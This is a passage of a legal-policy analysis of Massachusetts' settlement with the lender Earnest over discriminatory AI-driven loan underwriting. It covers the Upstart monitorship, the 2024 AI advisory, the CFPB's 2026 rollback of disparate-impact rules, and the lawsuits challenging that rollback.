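There is a case for leaving the details open, because a fixed method might soon be out of date. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) reviewed 15 legal actions over allegedly discriminatory algorithms. They note that many models can be about equally accurate while producing different disparities, but that investigators lack efficient ways to find the fairer ones. But with the details left open, Earnest could run a weak test every year and still argue that it had kept its promise.

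### Self-testing and the Upstart monitor

Earnest may hire an outside reviewer but does not have to. If it does, it stays responsible for the result and must tell the Attorney General whom it hired and for what work. Upstart accepted much closer outside scrutiny. After two advocacy groups objected to its use of educational data, it signed an agreement with them to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Relman Colfax received data on Upstart's model and applicants and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

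The Upstart reports show what an outsider can contribute. Relman Colfax found that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 and identified alternative models that would raise it. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), it estimated the cost of two of them:

| | Smaller change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in accepted loans | 3.7% | 10.5% |
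| Fall in expected profit for Upstart's lenders and investors | 3.6% | 12.2% |

The monitor thought the first would probably have been a viable replacement, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The profit estimates assume that the existing model predicts repayment perfectly, which the monitor knew was false.

Relman Colfax and Upstart then disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must give up. Relman Colfax argued that a fairer model is good enough if its performance falls within the existing model's normal range of uncertainty. In one experiment, a fairer model scored 8.9 points worse on Upstart's error measure when tested on loans from the period used to build it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Some information from the later loans had leaked into the fairer model's design, so this result is only suggestive. Upstart replied that Relman Colfax's standard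 would make its predictions unacceptably inaccurate, and that the two models should be compared directly.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected this one, which the monitor could not force it to adopt. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warned that lenders may rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one exactly.

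Thresholds also affected how the parties described the results. Relman Colfax found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat worse interest rates, but the disparities were below its threshold of 0.30. The parties' announcement, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024), stated that the monitor found no pricing disparities. Readers can compare the announcement with the public versions of Relman Colfax's reports, although the 2022 version omits commercially sensitive details. Earnest's settlement does not give outsiders similar access, though the Attorney General can go to court if the company violates it.

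### Reporting and enforcement

The deadlines run from the day the settlement was filed in court. If it was filed on 10 July 2025, the day it was announced, the deadlines were as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Review compliance with ECOA, Regulation B and the settlement | 180 days from filing | 6 January 2026 |
| Correct any problems | 90 days from the end of the review | 6 April 2026 |
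| Send the first written report | 60 days from the end of the corrections | 5 June 2026 |
| Send annual reports | Three years after the first report | About June 2029 |

Each period starts when Earnest finishes the previous step, so finishing early brings the next deadline forward. On this timetable, the first report was due about six weeks before the federal rule on disparate impact changed.

The settlement does not require anyone to publish the reports, and the Attorney General must keep private any confidential information Earnest provides. Her office can request additional reports during the three years, and raw data about Massachusetts consumers with no stated time limit. The bans and testing duties also have no end date, and their wording does not limit them to Massachusetts applicants.

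If the office believes Earnest has broken these terms, it must notify the company before going to court. Earnest then has ten days to respond, and the two sides must meet within two weeks of the notice. Under the settlement, fixing the problem in that time does not guarantee that Earnest will avoid a court case.

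## How far the case tests the 2024 advisory, and how it was received

On 16 April 2024, almost fifteen months before the settlement, Campbell's office published the *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection*, which told developers, suppliers and users that existing state law covers AI to the same extent as any other product. An advisory creates no duties of its own. It tells companies how the Attorney General reads the statutes, and a court may read them differently.

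Much of the advisory is about selling AI, including advertising functions that a system lacks. Only a few passages are relevant to a lender like Earnest.

| The 2024 advisory | The allegations against Earnest |
|---|---|
| ECOA requires accurate, specific reasons for a refusal, even if the lender uses AI | Earnest gave wrong or vague reasons |
| Using AI in breach of federal consumer protection law may also violate Chapter 93A | Three practices violated ECOA and "thereby" Chapter 93A |
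| Chapter 151B, the state anti-discrimination law, bans algorithms that discriminate in purpose or effect | No claim under Chapter 151B |
| Untested claims that an AI system is unbiased or lawful are unfair or deceptive | No false claim about bias, but Earnest advertised its technology without adequate safeguards |
| Users of AI must protect personal data | No claim about data security |

The case matches the advisory most closely on notices and ECOA. The absence of Chapter 151B from the case is more surprising, because the advisory relies on that statute for its main warning about discriminatory models. The statute's wording may explain the absence. Its general clause on credit, section 4(14), lists sex, gender identity, marital status, age and sexual orientation, but not race or national origin. A separate clause covers race in mortgage lending. The advisory doesn't mention this limit.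 It cites *Lopez v. Commonwealth* for the point that Chapter 151B reaches practices that are "discriminatory in operation", but that 2012 case was about promotion exams for police officers, and the statute plainly bans racial discrimination in employment.

The office went further on testing in its case against Earnest than it had in the advisory. In the advisory, it condemned untested claims about an AI system but did not list the use of an untested model as a violation in itself. In 2025, it alleged that such use was a violation. A lender that made no promises about its model could have read the advisory without learning that failing to test the model might be unlawful on its own.

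The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office did not mention the advisory in the settlement, but part of the settlement's definition of an AI model repeats almost word for word the advisory's definition, which came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The press release cites the advisory near the end as background and does not suggest that Earnest violated it.

### Old law, old conduct and no ruling

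The default-rate variable, the staff overrides and the immigration rule all ended before the advisory was issued in April 2024, so Earnest could hardly have violated it through them. Only the allegations about notices and testing have no end date, so they might cover later conduct.

This timing fits the office's position that the law already covered AI. If the advisory had created new duties, the office could not fairly have applied them to loans from 2015. The office treated the duties as already in force and relied on statutes from the 1960s and 1970s.

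The settlement does not prove that the Attorney General's office was right. Earnest denied the allegations, and a company may pay $2.5 million to end a weak case if fighting it would cost more. The agreement also sets no precedent, so another lender could contest each step of the office's argument.

The case also did not raise the hardest questions about AI, because Earnest had clearly used the default rate. A much better test of the advisory would be a contested case in which a machine-learning model penalised the same graduates without using that variable. A court would then have to decide which practice the borrowers were challenging, whether the lender could justify it, and what "specific reasons" the rejection notice should give.

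### How lawyers and advocates read the case

Most of the published commentary came from advocates for borrowers and from law firms that advise lenders. These firms have a commercial interest in telling clients about new risks.

Five days after the announcement, the law firm Paul Hastings published a client alert, *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), describing the case as a "tried-and-true theory" with a new twist focused on AI. The firm noted that disputes over cohort default rates had faded as lenders changed their practices. It advised clients to keep testing for disparate impact despite the federal retreat, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. It also noted that states were hiring staff who had recently left the CFPB.

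The law firm Hudson Cook paid more attention to the settlement's governance terms. In *No AI Law?*, Metrey (2025) called them a "roadmap" and suggested that companies licensing models from others might adopt a version of them. This is sensible practical advice, though the terms bind only Earnest.

Metrey's account of the default-rate allegation is less reliable. He wrote that, according to the Attorney General, the problem was not the use of this public data but the failure to test its effects. The settlement contradicts this. Paragraph 42 alleges that Earnest violated ECOA "each time" it used the variable, and paragraph 43 alleges that the use itself discriminated by race. The failure to test is a separate allegation in paragraph 58. Earnest also had to give up the variable permanently. If its only fault had been the failure to test, it could have run the test and kept the variable. Metrey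 also wrote that Earnest "neither admitted nor denied" the allegations, but paragraph 7 records a denial.

Metrey's reading would let other lenders keep such a variable as long as they tested for disparities. Under the office's theory, however, a lender that found an unjustified disparity and kept using the variable would be in a worse position than before, because it would know about the harm. Chapter 93A allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation that a company knew or should have known was unlawful. At the maximum penalty, one violation on each of 500 applications would total the $2.5 million that Earnest paid, although the settlement does not explain how the parties arrived at that sum.

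The advocacy group Protect Borrowers used the case as a precedent in a new dispute. In May 2026 its director, Pierce, criticised the lender College Ave for offering a loan only to graduate students preparing for "high-demand STEM careers", fields in which women and Black and Latino students are underrepresented. He cited the Earnest case as evidence that such targeting can bring discrimination charges. With the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the group also wrote to the trade association that represents both lenders, asking how its members were managing the risk. The comparison is limited because Earnest used a school's default rate to score applicants, while College Ave chose which degrees to finance, and no court has ruled on either practice.

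### The federal reversal

By the time Pierce wrote, the federal basis for such complaints was disappearing. Following Executive Order 14281 on disparate impact, issued in April 2025, the CFPB had proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the rule unchanged on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral factor can still be illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for race in order to help or harm a group. Nobody alleged that Earnest chose the default rate for that purpose.

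The CFPB based the change on ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and that reading fits the law's purpose. Federal employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids a seller to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other protected grounds.

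The challengers reply that "on the basis of" refers to effects. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* when it explained why neutral job requirements could be illegal, and Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA in 1976. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answered that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice between them proves little.

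Another part of *Inclusive Communities* fits the CFPB's position less well, because the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which has no wording about effects and resembles ECOA fairly closely. The CFPB pointed out that this section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exceptions, by contrast, allow lenders to do things that might otherwise count as intentional discrimination, such as asking about marital status. This difference is real, but the Court said little about why the loan section covers disparate impact, so either side could be right about how it would rule on ECOA.

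Lower courts have mostly favoured the challengers. The CFPB acknowledged that two federal appeals courts had found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two more had assumed it does, but objected that none had analysed the statute's text closely.

### The lawsuits in Washington and Massachusetts

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two of them, the companies BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination and allege that they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back. They have a financial interest, but if the allegation is true, the rule is reducing the kind of testing that Earnest must continue under its settlement.

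The plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis for the rule was inadequate, that the 32-day comment period over the Thanksgiving holiday was too short, and that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, held the post unlawfully.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) explains that the suit challenges the same rule, including its parts on discouraging applicants and on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new case as widening an "ongoing legal battle", so the Washington case was still unresolved at the end of October. Appeals from the two courts go to different appeals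 courts, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to step in if those courts disagreed.

The Consumer Finance Monitor suspects that the administration wanted a lawsuit that would take the question of whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims to the Supreme Court. It expects the district court and the appeals court in Washington to allow such claims if they reach the issue, but thinks the claims would face "strong headwinds" at the Supreme Court. A ruling against the CFPB on procedure alone would send the rule back to the agency without settling the question.

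### What would remain of the Massachusetts case

If the Supreme Court adopted the CFPB's reading, it would be interpreting the statute as Congress wrote it in the 1970s. The ECOA claim over the default rate would therefore fail even for loans that Earnest considered in 2016, when Regulation B still contained the effects test. The settlement would probably stand, because Earnest gave up its right to contest the agreement's validity.

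Until such a ruling, a Massachusetts judge does not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts decide for themselves what a statute means. However, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes down the rule. A new ECOA claim about lending after July 2026 would therefore be harder to win than one about Earnest's earlier conduct.

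The claim about rejection notices would still stand, because ECOA itself requires lenders to give specific reasons and the 2026 rule did not change that duty. The claim about staff discretion would also stand because it never relied on ECOA, though it depends on a broad view of what counts as unfair.

The office would have to rely on Chapter 93A alone for the default-rate variable and the immigration rule. Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate legal test from disparate impact, and their analysis shows how an argument over the default rate might go.

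The office would need to show a substantial injury. Paying a higher interest rate is a financial loss, which courts generally accept as a substantial injury. Gillis and colleagues think the required disparity might be larger than in a disparate impact case, but suggest that a small gap between groups could still seriously harm a few people.

The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Graduates who refinance cannot change where they studied. Earnest could reply that these graduates were free to apply to another lender. But an applicant who was given the wrong reason for a rejection would not have known that her school was the problem, so the faulty notices would strengthen the office's case on this point.

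Finally, the harm must outweigh the benefits. If a lender could count everything it gains from automated underwriting, it could justify almost any variable. Gillis and colleagues count only the accuracy gained from the specific practice. For Earnest, that would be the accuracy gained by using the default rate, and neither side has published that figure.

The researchers' unfairness test could sometimes require more of a lender than disparate impact does, because it has no cap on lost accuracy. On German credit data, it could accept models that nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but were 4.5% less accurate. The strictest version required four points less disparity for every point of accuracy lost, and the most lenient required one. No Massachusetts court has adopted either ratio.

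State case law partly supports the office. In *Commonwealth v. Fremont Investment & Loan* (2008), the state's highest court upheld an order restricting foreclosures on subprime mortgages that the lender should have expected borrowers to default on. The lender argued that the industry had accepted such loans when it made them, but the court found that they were probably unfair anyway. *Fremont* supports the idea that a loan can be unfair even if no specific law bans it. However, the case did not involve discrimination, and the harm fell on the people who took the loans, so it does not establish that an unintended gap between racial groups is unfair.

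The office could avoid that problem by leaving race out and arguing that judging any borrower by other people's defaults is unfair. But all credit scoring relies partly on how similar borrowers behaved, so this argument would threaten ordinary lending and would probably be harder to win.

The allegation about missing tests would be weaker if neither ECOA nor Chapter 93A forbids disparate impact, because it would be unclear why a lender must test for it. Chapter 151B would not provide a reason for race in student lending if courts follow the list in its credit clause, which omits race. It might be more useful against a loan like College Ave's, because the list includes sex, but a court would still have to accept that the clause covers unintended effects.

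### Other states and federal pressure

Other states have relied more directly on their own discrimination laws. After the CFPB published its rule, New York's Department of Financial Services told lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be illegal under state law, as Pierce reported. New Jersey had adopted rules in December 2025 explaining how disparate impact works under its Law Against Discrimination. This approach is safer than the one Massachusetts took with Earnest because it doesn't depend on the meaning of ECOA or on a broad reading of unfairness.

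Even some supporters of the CFPB's rule expected state law to limit its effect. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race for testing, since other laws still required them to watch for disparities. Those laws include the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not ordinary student loans, so student borrowers depend more on the states.

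Executive Order 14281 directed the US Attorney General to determine whether federal law displaces state rules that impose disparate impact liability. ECOA is an obstacle to displacing those rules, because it preserves state laws on credit discrimination unless they conflict with it, and the CFPB may not declare a conflict where the state law gives applicants more protection.

In December 2025 another executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Chapter 93A is harder for the task force to challenge because it is a general consumer law that Massachusetts passed decades before lenders used AI.
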